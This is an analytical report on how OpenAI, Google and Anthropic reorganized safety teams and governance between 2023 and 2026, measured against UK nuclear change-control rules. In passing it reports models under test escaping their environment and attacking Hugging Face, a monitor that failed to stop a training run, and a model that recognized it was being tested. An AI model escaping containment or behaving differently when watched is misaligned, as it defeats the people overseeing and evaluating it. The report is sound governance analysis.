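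Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. Kahn interprets their statement to mean that they wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to control future ones. If so, OpenAI was changing its research priorities as well as its structure.

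### Whether the computing power arrived

Leike said his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. They said its ordinary quarterly budget provided far less, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. These sources were anonymous, but William Saunders, a former member of the team, told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024).

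It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing power by July 2023. In the ten months before the team was disbanded, it should have received about 167 units if the promise meant 20% a year, 42 if it meant 5%, and 8 if it meant 1% at first. If the team had received 8 units, OpenAI would have been on schedule under the last reading and 95% short under the first. The routine refusals suggest, but don't prove, that OpenAI was not planning to catch up later.

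The promise was also vague about who should get the computing power. OpenAI had called the team its chief research bet on aligning superintelligence but expected many teams to contribute. In July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI to ask what steps it was taking to honor the promise. NDTV (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it would continue to uphold the promise, and a post in which Altman described it as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". The original wording partly supports Altman, because it gave the team no exclusive claim. But it doesn't support counting all safety work, because OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence and described its work on current models separately. Neither the reply nor the post, as NDTV reported them, included the amount of computing power already delivered.

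Kahn's sources also said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it computing power. If they were right, the team lost that influence in November 2023, six months before OpenAI dissolved the team. Most of the sources said access to chips got worse around then, though one said it had been a problem from the start. An organization chart would have shown no change, since Sutskever was still an employee.

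### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage's team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work. On October 23, 2024, he announced that he would leave two days later and that the team would break up.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave three main reasons for leaving. First, he lacked time for research he thought important, and OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, although he considered some limits reasonable. Second, he wanted to be less biased about the industry. Third, he had already told the executives and board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this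 controversial.

Unlike Leike, Brundage did not leave in protest. He encouraged people to work at OpenAI and praised its growing investment in safety. He may have been tactful because the company had offered to fund his next project, but nothing in his account suggests that it forced him out.

OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, took over the team's economic researchers. Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Josh Achiam was building. The remaining staff would move to other teams, but Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify how OpenAI was redeploying them. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* quotes a company spokesperson who fully supported Brundage's decision to work outside the industry. heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence* reports that OpenAI gave no reasons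 for dissolving the team.

Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified about its end when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said staff could look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. The newspaper also reported that she dated the end of Superalignment to late 2024, which conflicts with reporting from May 2024, so the article's dates are unreliable. Her experience still shows that a company can lose expertise when it closes a team, even if staff can look for other jobs there.

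### The new committee and its advisers

Eleven days after Leike's posts, the board created a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and recommend improvements (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors on the committee. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of Preparedness, Safety Systems and Alignment Science.

In September the board made the committee independent, with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, as chair. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman had left it. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee had already reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, a new model. It would also receive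 reports on monitoring after release.

A committee of outside directors depends on staff to explain what the tests mean, but all three safety leads on OpenAI's original committee left their posts within six months. In July, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning, though it told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety. John Schulman, the head of Alignment Science, left in August. Lilian Weng, the head of Safety Systems, left in November, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article about a later departure.

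OpenAI had also "reorganized research, safety, and policy teams" to begin using a new safety framework, but it did not specify in its September update which teams had moved. The stated aim was closer collaboration, and the reorganization may well have achieved it. Without details, outsiders cannot compare the old arrangement with the new one.

### What OpenAI's releases relied on

The public record does not show that any release depended on Superalignment. The team's work was meant for systems that did not exist yet, so losing it did not remove a premise from the safety argument for ChatGPT. The loss would matter later, when models became too capable for existing methods of supervision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety policy from December 2023, barred further development of any model that still rated "critical" for risk after safeguards. If the research needed to lower such a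 rating had not been done, OpenAI would have to stop developing the model or relax the rule. A safety argument that relies on a future solution is weaker once the people working on that solution leave, even if nothing changes for current users.

The one written link between the dissolved teams and a safety commitment is in the same framework, where OpenAI wrote that Preparedness would "call on and coordinate with relevant teams" and gave Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research as examples. Brundage had led Policy Research before leading AGI Readiness. The teams were only examples, so dissolving them did not break the commitment. But OpenAI was counting on advice from people with their expertise, and a change assessment should have established who would provide it instead.

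AGI Readiness was more closely connected to releases because of its past work. Brundage wrote that his teams had started OpenAI's external red-teaming program and driven its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests. OpenAI still used both practices for o1 in September 2024, but it is unclear whether his team was still involved. The team also advised executives and the board. Losing a policy adviser doesn't change a company's test results, but it may make its leaders worse at judging what those results leave out.

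Losing the staff who run safeguards would affect current models soonest, and Safety Systems and Preparedness did most of that work. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, told senators that Preparedness was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk. His move in July 2024 could therefore have mattered more to the next release than the end of Superalignment did. A company can also rush safety work before a release while every team is in place. Grassley (2024), a US senator, wrote to Altman about a Washington Post report in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety protocols for the launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model in the week Leike resigned.

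Long-term research can also improve current safeguards, though. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, notes that researchers working on AGI safety developed some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models. A company that stops such research may have fewer new safeguards years later.

### Which functions kept an owner

The table applies the baseline question to the work of these teams.

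| Function | Owner before | What changed | Owner afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI smarter than people | Superalignment | Both leaders left; other members moved to the research arm | Reassigned; lead unclear after Schulman left |
| Winning computing power for that research | Sutskever | He reportedly stopped directing the team in November 2023 | Apparently nobody |
| Research on AI's economic effects | AGI Readiness | The researchers moved together | Chief economist |
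| Advice to leaders on readiness for AGI | AGI Readiness | Brundage left; some projects moved to Mission Alignment | Unclear |
| External red-teaming and system cards | Policy Research, at first | Both practices continued | Unclear |
| Testing frontier models for catastrophic risks | Preparedness | Its head moved to another job | Preparedness |
| Safeguards on current models | Safety Systems | Its head left | Safety Systems |

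The economic research had the clearest handover, but it probably mattered least to whether a model was safe to release. OpenAI may have internally assigned someone to the tasks whose new owner is unclear. In its public statements from 2024, it described where people were going in general terms, such as "other teams", which does not identify who took over a task.

### A broken commitment or a normal redistribution

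Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could set the two groups against each other. Researchers who work beside the people building a model can also see problems earlier and get their methods adopted. Superalignment mainly did research, so it needed independence less than British Energy's safety division, which checked other people's work.

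Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that some people from the team had moved to places where they could work on similar projects, which supports the view that OpenAI was redistributing the research. But he estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on AGI safety remained by August 2024. He thought those who left had given up individually as the company shifted toward products. The estimate comes from a single critic, who had left in April, and it excludes people who worked only on the safety of current models. Still, Goldman's article names eight people who had gone, in addition to Sutskever and Leike.

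Until OpenAI changed its exit terms in 2024, former employees also risked losing their equity if they criticized the company. Their silence before then is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

OpenAI could have moved the researchers to other teams and still have given them too little computing power before that. There is good evidence that Superalignment received much less computing power than its members expected, and fairly good evidence that OpenAI lost many people with rare expertise. The evidence that this made any deployed model less safe is weak. Critics go too far when they treat the teams' closure as proof that current users are in danger, but OpenAI's general assurances don't establish that the work continued at the same strength.

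### What an advance assessment would have had to show

OpenAI may have assessed these changes privately. It could hardly have assessed the resignations of Superalignment's leaders in advance, but it chose to dissolve the team within days of their leaving. It could instead have appointed an acting head and kept the team together for a month or two while someone worked out what depended on it.

For Superalignment, the assessment would have had to list the team's research projects and record which would continue, under whom, and with how many people and chips. It would also have had to define the 20% pledge, with an amount of compute for each quarter, so that others could later check whether the research still received it. If OpenAI had decided that testing current models was a better use of the chips, it could have argued for that openly and explained what it would do if existing methods could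 not supervise a future model.

For AGI Readiness, the main task would have been to replace a source of criticism. The assessment should have named who would tell the board about gaps in the company's preparations, and checked that this person could reach the board without going through the executives being criticized. A list of transferred projects wouldn't establish that. The company would also have had to ask people like Campbell whether they would accept the jobs offered, because a plan that assumes everyone will stay can fail within weeks.

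OpenAI also needed to consider the changes together, as ONR expects nuclear operators to do. Between May and November 2024, it dissolved two safety teams, replaced or lost the heads of three safety functions, and reorganized research, safety and policy. After Weng left in November, a reviewer would have had to ask who was left from the group that advised the board in May, and whether they could still explain to Kolter's committee why a model was safe to release.

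## OpenAI and Google in 2026: safety teams merged, split up and moved

In February 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, the team that was due to inherit some of AGI Readiness's projects in 2024. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported on February 11 that the company had confirmed giving the members other roles. Josh Achiam, the team's leader, became "chief futurist". Mission Alignment had lasted 16 months, so anyone tracing one of those projects would now have to find out where it went in 2024 and again in 2026.

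The changes that followed in the summer came closer to OpenAI's products, because they affected Safety Systems and Preparedness.

### Safety moves under research

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stopped directly overseeing safety and security in 2026 to concentrate on raising capital and building data centers. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an anonymous blog post citing The Information, safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president.

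On July 10 WIRED reported that OpenAI had reorganized to integrate its safety and research teams. Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Heidecke had probably reported to Chen directly, and if so, the top safety job moved down a level.

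Other senior people left around the same time. Achiam resigned four days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, left in July, and that the exit of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, became public in August.

One reason Chen's memo gave for the merger was that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and the time between releases had fallen greatly. Faster releases can reduce the safety capacity available for each one even if nobody leaves. Suppose 20 testers each work 220 days a year, or 4,400 days in total. With four releases a year, each gets 1,100 days of testing, and with eight, each gets 550. Automation may make up the difference, but someone has to check that it does. According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*,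 from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the outside evaluator Apollo Research said that good behavior in tests couldn't establish whether OpenAI's Astra model was aligned, because testing time was short and the model often recognized that it was in a test.

### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its catastrophic-risk team, at the end of July. A few weeks before the report, OpenAI had disclosed that models being tested had escaped their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody has shown that the breach led to the reorganization, or that the reorganization made another breach more likely.

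OpenAI denied the report on August 18. A spokesperson told reporters, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) both include the denial. Engadget apologized for its original article and wrote that, as it understood the matter, the only change to the team was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led it. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment, but it did not retract its article and pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn the report.

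Both sides agree that Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness. OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February, so he held the post for about five months. He now studies the implications of self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Both sides also agree that senior staff are responsible for particular subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity.

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team and gave the team's duties to staff in existing teams. OpenAI says the team continues. If Engadget is right that only the head changed, the subject leaders may have had the same duties before July, and the reorganization was much smaller than the first reports suggested.

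Most of the outlets that repeated the story relied on the same Financial Times article, so their number doesn't help settle this. The OECD's AI incident monitor logged the disbanding in a machine-written entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), two days before OpenAI's denial.

For a safety argument, the existence of a team matters less than what its members do. People from different departments might meet every week and assess each model together, or a team might keep its name while each specialist reports separately to a manager. The argument depends on someone combining the findings into one judgment about the model and having the power to act on it. OpenAI's statement suggests that this is Jain, who was interim head of safety systems in July and presumably still runs that department. She may have help from the Safety Advisory Group,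 which could also consider the risks together. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had consolidated governance of this work under that group.

OpenAI's Preparedness team had little continuity in leadership. Aleksander Mądry led it until July 2024, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and then stepped down in 2025, and Scandinaro arrived in February 2026.

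### The October departures and the nuclear comparison

At the start of October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over an alleged leak of sensitive information. According to 华尔街见闻, the three had been leading authors of a paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Outsiders cannot tell from the allegation how good the researchers' work was or who would continue it.

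On October 3 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch, which covered the essay, reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals.

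Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems, and improving the safeguards in response. He argues that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. A company can learn from a chatbot's rude answer and fix the problem the next day, but it might not get the chance to do so after a disaster.

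He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." According to the Chinese retelling of his account, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Before developers build much stronger models, he also wants them to find a scientific way to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He thinks the pressure for this has to come from outside, since OpenAI's staff are too busy with the next launch to consider major changes.

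One incident in the essay shows what he means by layers. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face breach, but they failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. A baseline would record this as a gap in staffing cover or authority as well as a software problem. There may have been nobody on duty, or the person on duty may have been unable to tell how serious the alarm was or had to find a manager first. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a better detector would not help with any of them.

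Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches, but he is a weaker authority on nuclear power, where careful procedures can exist mainly on paper, as the inspections at Hartlepool showed. The comparison is also little help in judging cost. A nuclear operator already knows most of the ways a reactor can fail and spends years planning a change to it, while an AI developer is often testing for abilities that no earlier model had.

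People who know OpenAI well disagreed about the essay. 华尔街见闻 reports that Achiam endorsed its central criticism and thought safety practices adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, thought iterative deployment might have made sense at the time of GPT-3, a model from 2020. An online commentator known as roon told him that iterative deployment had been a great success. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, compared AI's last few years to a leap from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers. Aviation learned slowly from its accidents, and in Barak's view AI doesn't have time to do the same. The comparison could support Robinson, because it makes learning by accident look dangerous. But it also means AI developers can't adopt a finished set of rules, as a new airline can.

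OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. None of these measures addresses who would take over Robinson's work. He had advertised for a "safety transparency editor" on September 10, so OpenAI may have been adding people to that work. But Robinson had overseen 12 safety reports and presumably knew things about how OpenAI wrote them that a new editor would need time to learn.

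### Google moves a team the other way

OpenAI moved safety staff closer to the people who build models, while Google moved some of its safety staff further away. In late August the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech reported that Google was transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles areas such as law and public policy. According to the group's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the move led to fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

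The fear about access is that a team outside DeepMind may hear about a new model later, or need permission to test it. Google could address this by showing that team members can use the same unreleased models and internal tools as before.

The effect on the team's independence is less clear. A reviewer outside DeepMind no longer works for the people who want to release the model, which should help. But managers in a division that defends the company in public might prefer not to have a damaging finding in writing. The team could also gain a better view of AI products from the rest of Google. Much depends on whether the team's leader can still bring a concern to the forum that approves DeepMind's releases.

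The move can't be traced to a particular safety argument. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell who oversaw the model inside the company, so those people may or may not have included some of the 90.

### Built in or kept apart

OpenAI's executives argue that safety works better inside development. In his memo, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen wrote that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team present during training can suggest a different design, while a team that first sees a model just before launch can do little except approve or delay it. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying that more capable technology needed more robust safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper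 integration between research, safety and security and model development".

In practice, a central risk team can also become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and its members may understand the system less well than its engineers do. The Next Web points out that many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, thinks this structure matters more than how many safety leaders have left. If Jain wants more time for tests, she must first convince Glaese, who is also responsible for research, and then perhaps Chen. Both may agree with her, but a company that relies on their agreement makes its safety argument depend on the character of two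 managers with research goals to meet.

The other criticism is that nobody sees the whole risk once each subject has its own owner. For example, a model might be fairly good at finding security flaws and at working for days without supervision. The cybersecurity lead might judge that the first ability falls below the danger threshold, and the self-improvement lead might decide the same about the second. Together, the two abilities could let the model break into a system and stay there. Specialists in different teams are less likely to notice such combinations by chance, so someone has to look for them.

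Past cases don't clearly favor either arrangement. British Energy's safety division was separate but had too few staff to do its checks properly, and Superalignment was also separate but couldn't get the computing power it wanted.

The two arguments are mostly about different jobs. People who design safeguards and run tests need to be close to the model, and they lose little by sharing a manager with its developers. The person who decides whether the tests are good enough should not have a launch date to meet. OpenAI could therefore integrate most of its safety staff and still keep a small group outside research to judge the evidence as a whole and report to the board. Part of this structure already exists, because the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. Its success depends on whether the committee hears from safety staff directly or only through the executives who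 run research.

### Two models that OpenAI held back

Since the July reorganization, OpenAI has twice held back a model. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. At the end of September it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed OpenAI's safety tests, as Constantin reported. According to a headline in 华尔街见闻, the cancellation came on the eve of the company's developer conference.

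These decisions are better evidence than a statement about priorities, because OpenAI presumably gave something up by making them. They count against the claim that nobody at OpenAI could stop a release once safety reported to research. The company had also itself disclosed the Hugging Face breach, at the security conference Black Hat.

The decisions to stop two models are still limited evidence about the new structure. Specialists may have designed the tests under the old one, in which case the decisions show that the earlier work was good and that executives respected it. The harder test will come when a result is ambiguous and specialists disagree about it. The Next Web observed in August that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the model. If the de facto successor to the head of Preparedness made the decision, the new arrangement passed an early test, but we can infer less from it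 about future decisions if Altman made it himself after a public embarrassment.

### Screening the OpenAI changes

The UK procedure for nuclear sites can show what OpenAI would have had to establish in advance if it had held a nuclear licence. This exercise uses only public facts, so an insider might categorize the changes differently. Mitigations don't affect the category, so the exercise leaves out OpenAI's assurance that other people have taken over the work.

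| Change | Likely category alone | Enabler | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes Mission Alignment | 3, because responsibilities move between departments | Each project has a named new owner or a written reason for stopping | A list of the projects |
| Altman hands safety to Chen and security to Brockman | 2, because it affects whole departments | The head of safety keeps a written right to go to Altman and the board | How often safety staff met Altman before and after |
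| Safety and research merge, and Heidecke leaves | 2, because it changes a whole department | A successor formally accepts Heidecke's duties before he goes | Who could delay a launch before and after |
| Preparedness loses its head, and perhaps its separate team | 2 if OpenAI split the team; 3 if only the head left | One named person accepts responsibility for judging each model's combined risks | Whether the subject leaders' duties, staff or computing resources changed |
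| OpenAI dismisses three researchers | 3, because it is a small cut | Others take over any tests or monitors they maintained before the next launch relies on them | What they maintained |
| Robinson resigns | Exempt if a qualified successor takes the same duties; otherwise 3 | A successor completes a launch report under supervision | Whether he had a deputy |

The changes in the second and third rows resemble ONR's example of a company that downgrades its head of safety, because both put more managers between the safety staff and the chief executive.

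A company can't always delay the changes in the last two rows. If it believes an employee has mishandled secrets, it is unlikely to keep that person on to train a successor. But it can check the same day which safeguards the person maintained and hold any launch that depends on those safeguards.

Taken together, the changes probably belong in Category 1, at least if the first reports about Preparedness were right. In under eight months, they affected who led the safety teams, who assessed catastrophic risks, who oversaw the safety reports and whom all these people answered to. If only one of these changes were handled badly, the other safeguards might still catch a dangerous model, but if all of them were, there might be no one both able to recognize the danger and in a position to act on it. OpenAI could reasonably object that the total number of safety staff may not have fallen and that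 it never planned the resignations. Category 2 is defensible if one leaves out the October departures and accepts OpenAI's account of Preparedness, but the case is then borderline, and the UK rule is to choose the higher category.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI split up the changes to avoid scrutiny, and it had no regulator to avoid. But reviewing changes separately can miss how they affect each other, whatever the intention. A manager who reviewed only the Preparedness change in July could have assumed that a stable safety department would absorb the work, when that department had just lost its leader.

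A UK nuclear operator would have started with one proposal covering the merger, the new reporting lines and Preparedness, and waited for ONR's formal agreement. OpenAI has no equivalent regulator, so its board committee would be the obvious substitute. The transition could have had two stages. In the first, the engineers who build safeguards would have joined the research teams, which would bring most of the benefit Chen described. In the second, the people who judge the test results would have moved, but only after the subject leaders had assessed one model in parallel with the old team and either reached a similar conclusion or could explain why theirs was better.

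This would have taken time, and Chen could answer that a delay would mean safety staff kept getting involved too late. That is a fair argument against delaying the first stage, which could begin almost at once. It is a less convincing argument against delaying the second, because one parallel assessment might take no longer than a single release cycle.

OpenAI can still do part of the review afterward. Its decision to slow a model in early August came within days of the reported change to Preparedness, so it was in effect an unplanned test of the new structure. The company's records should show who first noticed that the model had reached the threshold, how long the warning took to reach someone who could act, and whether anyone involved in passing it on had to ask someone who had already left.

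## OpenAI and Anthropic: changes of board, ownership and corporate form

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) puts the purchase or merger of a nuclear licensee in Category 1, the top class in its illustrative classification, even if every reactor and operator stays in place. ONR warns that such a deal could reduce nuclear expertise on the board, create conflicting standards, and leave managers unsure who is responsible for what.

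A new owner can also cut a site's budget. ONR does not routinely audit a licensee's finances, but its inspectors watch for indirect signs of trouble, such as unfilled vacancies, late maintenance and unfunded plant improvements. If they suspect a shortage of money, ONR may examine the company's accounts, its investment plans and any agreement that lets a parent company control its budget. When a company applies for a licence, ONR also asks the government for assurances about the company's finances. These assurances cover only the time of licensing, and finances can change quickly, as British Energy's did in 2002.

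The US Atomic Energy Act forbids transferring a reactor licence, directly or by taking control of the company that holds it, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. The buyer has to show that it has the money and technical competence to run the plant.

British Energy's staff cuts became an issue in one of these proceedings in 2000. AmerGen, a two-year-old company, wanted to take over the licence for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service asked to intervene. Lawyers for AmerGen and the plant's operator argued that the UK audit did not address AmerGen or Oyster Creek. The group answered that British Energy owned half of AmerGen, which had almost no record of its own and was relying on the experience of its other half-owner, PECO Energy. The group was campaigning against the sale, but its argument was sound, because if PECO's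 record was evidence of how the plant would be run, British Energy's was too.

Regulators examine these deals because a new owner can change a company's budget, expertise and priorities without altering the plant. A new owner can change an AI developer in the same ways without altering its models.

### OpenAI fires and rehires its chief executive

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. On November 17 it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

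An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so nobody knows what would have happened if the board had been trying to stop a dangerous model. Still, the board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive and couldn't make the decision last a week. A safety case that relied on the board as a final safeguard would have lost support in those four days, although the board's formal powers hadn't changed. The reversal was an undercutting defeater, because it weakened the reason for believing that the board could stop a release but didn't show that it couldn't.

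A board may find it easier to delay a release than to fire a chief executive, because a delay threatens fewer jobs and investments. The board could also expect more sympathy from staff if it explained its reasons.

Most of OpenAI's board was also replaced. ONR does not necessarily count a change of directors as an organizational change, but it warns that such a change can create significant safety risks and considers it good practice to assess those risks with the same procedure. At OpenAI, that would have meant checking whether the new directors knew which risks the old board had accepted, and who on the staff could explain them.

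### The 2025 restructuring and its conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and set conditions.

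Under OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them. The memorandum also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. If a reorganization made the committee doubt the people who ran the safety tests, it could therefore stop a release without having to show that the model had failed one. OpenAI had already announced in 2024 that the committee could delay releases, but it could have reversed that decision by itself. Reversing it now would mean breaking its agreement with the attorney general.

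Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the public benefit form itself, which requires directors only to balance the two. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. Such a notice could prompt a reassessment, but the attorney general's job is to check that OpenAI keeps its commitments, and her office is not set up to judge whether a particular model's safety case still holds.

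Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." These directors would have to discipline a board they belong to. However, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

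Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates, not the committee, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal Safety Advisory Group has assessed the risks and recommended safeguards. The committee has to step in to prevent a release, which it can do only if someone tells it about a problem in time. By contrast, a UK nuclear operator's own procedure may require it to wait for ONR's agreement before making a Category 1 change.

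It therefore matters whether Altman has designated anyone. He reportedly handed oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, in 2026. If he also handed Chen the decision on releases, Chen now approves models that his own division built. The 2025 conditions would all still be in force, but one of the people they were meant to check would be a different person.

OpenAI seems to be preparing for a stock market listing, since Axios described last summer's departures of senior executives as a "pre-IPO refresh". Selling new shares would shrink the foundation's stake, from 26% to about 23.6% if OpenAI issued one new share for every ten that exist. The foundation would keep its power to appoint directors, because under the memorandum that power does not depend on the size of its stake.

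### Anthropic's trust gains and loses a majority

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. Instead it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a plan for the trust to choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority.

In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), found that the trust had not replaced him by early October. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six directors in office. Under the certificate of incorporation in force at the time, the chief executive,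 Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a launch and the other three had not.

The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, so its legal power was intact. But a safety case written in April could have claimed that most directors answered to an independent body, and that claim would have been false by June, even though nobody had amended the charter or sold a share. Nuclear operators treat a long vacancy in a safety role as a possible trigger for their change procedure, and the same rule would have covered this vacancy.

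Critics had long doubted that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, alter or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. loops found no provision for this in the certificate of incorporation, under which converting the trust's special share into ordinary ones required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops therefore presumed that the provision was in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement that may restrict whom the trust can appoint was also not public.

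The trust also has a right to advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. This is a useful precedent because Anthropic has already accepted that an independent body should know about a change of ownership before it happens.

### Control of Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes how control of the company is divided. The trust elects and removes the majority of directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Ordinary investors have the remaining 49.9%.

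Figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Amazon and Google, which have large commercial dealings with Anthropic, hold non-voting shares. Buying more of these shares would not give them control, though a supplier of computing power can apply pressure in other ways.

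If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportion as those of the ordinary shareholders. For example, if the founders deadlock over a proposal that ordinary shareholders favor by 60 to 40, the founders' votes also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Outside investors normally can't affect such a vote, but they could decide it when the founders deadlock.

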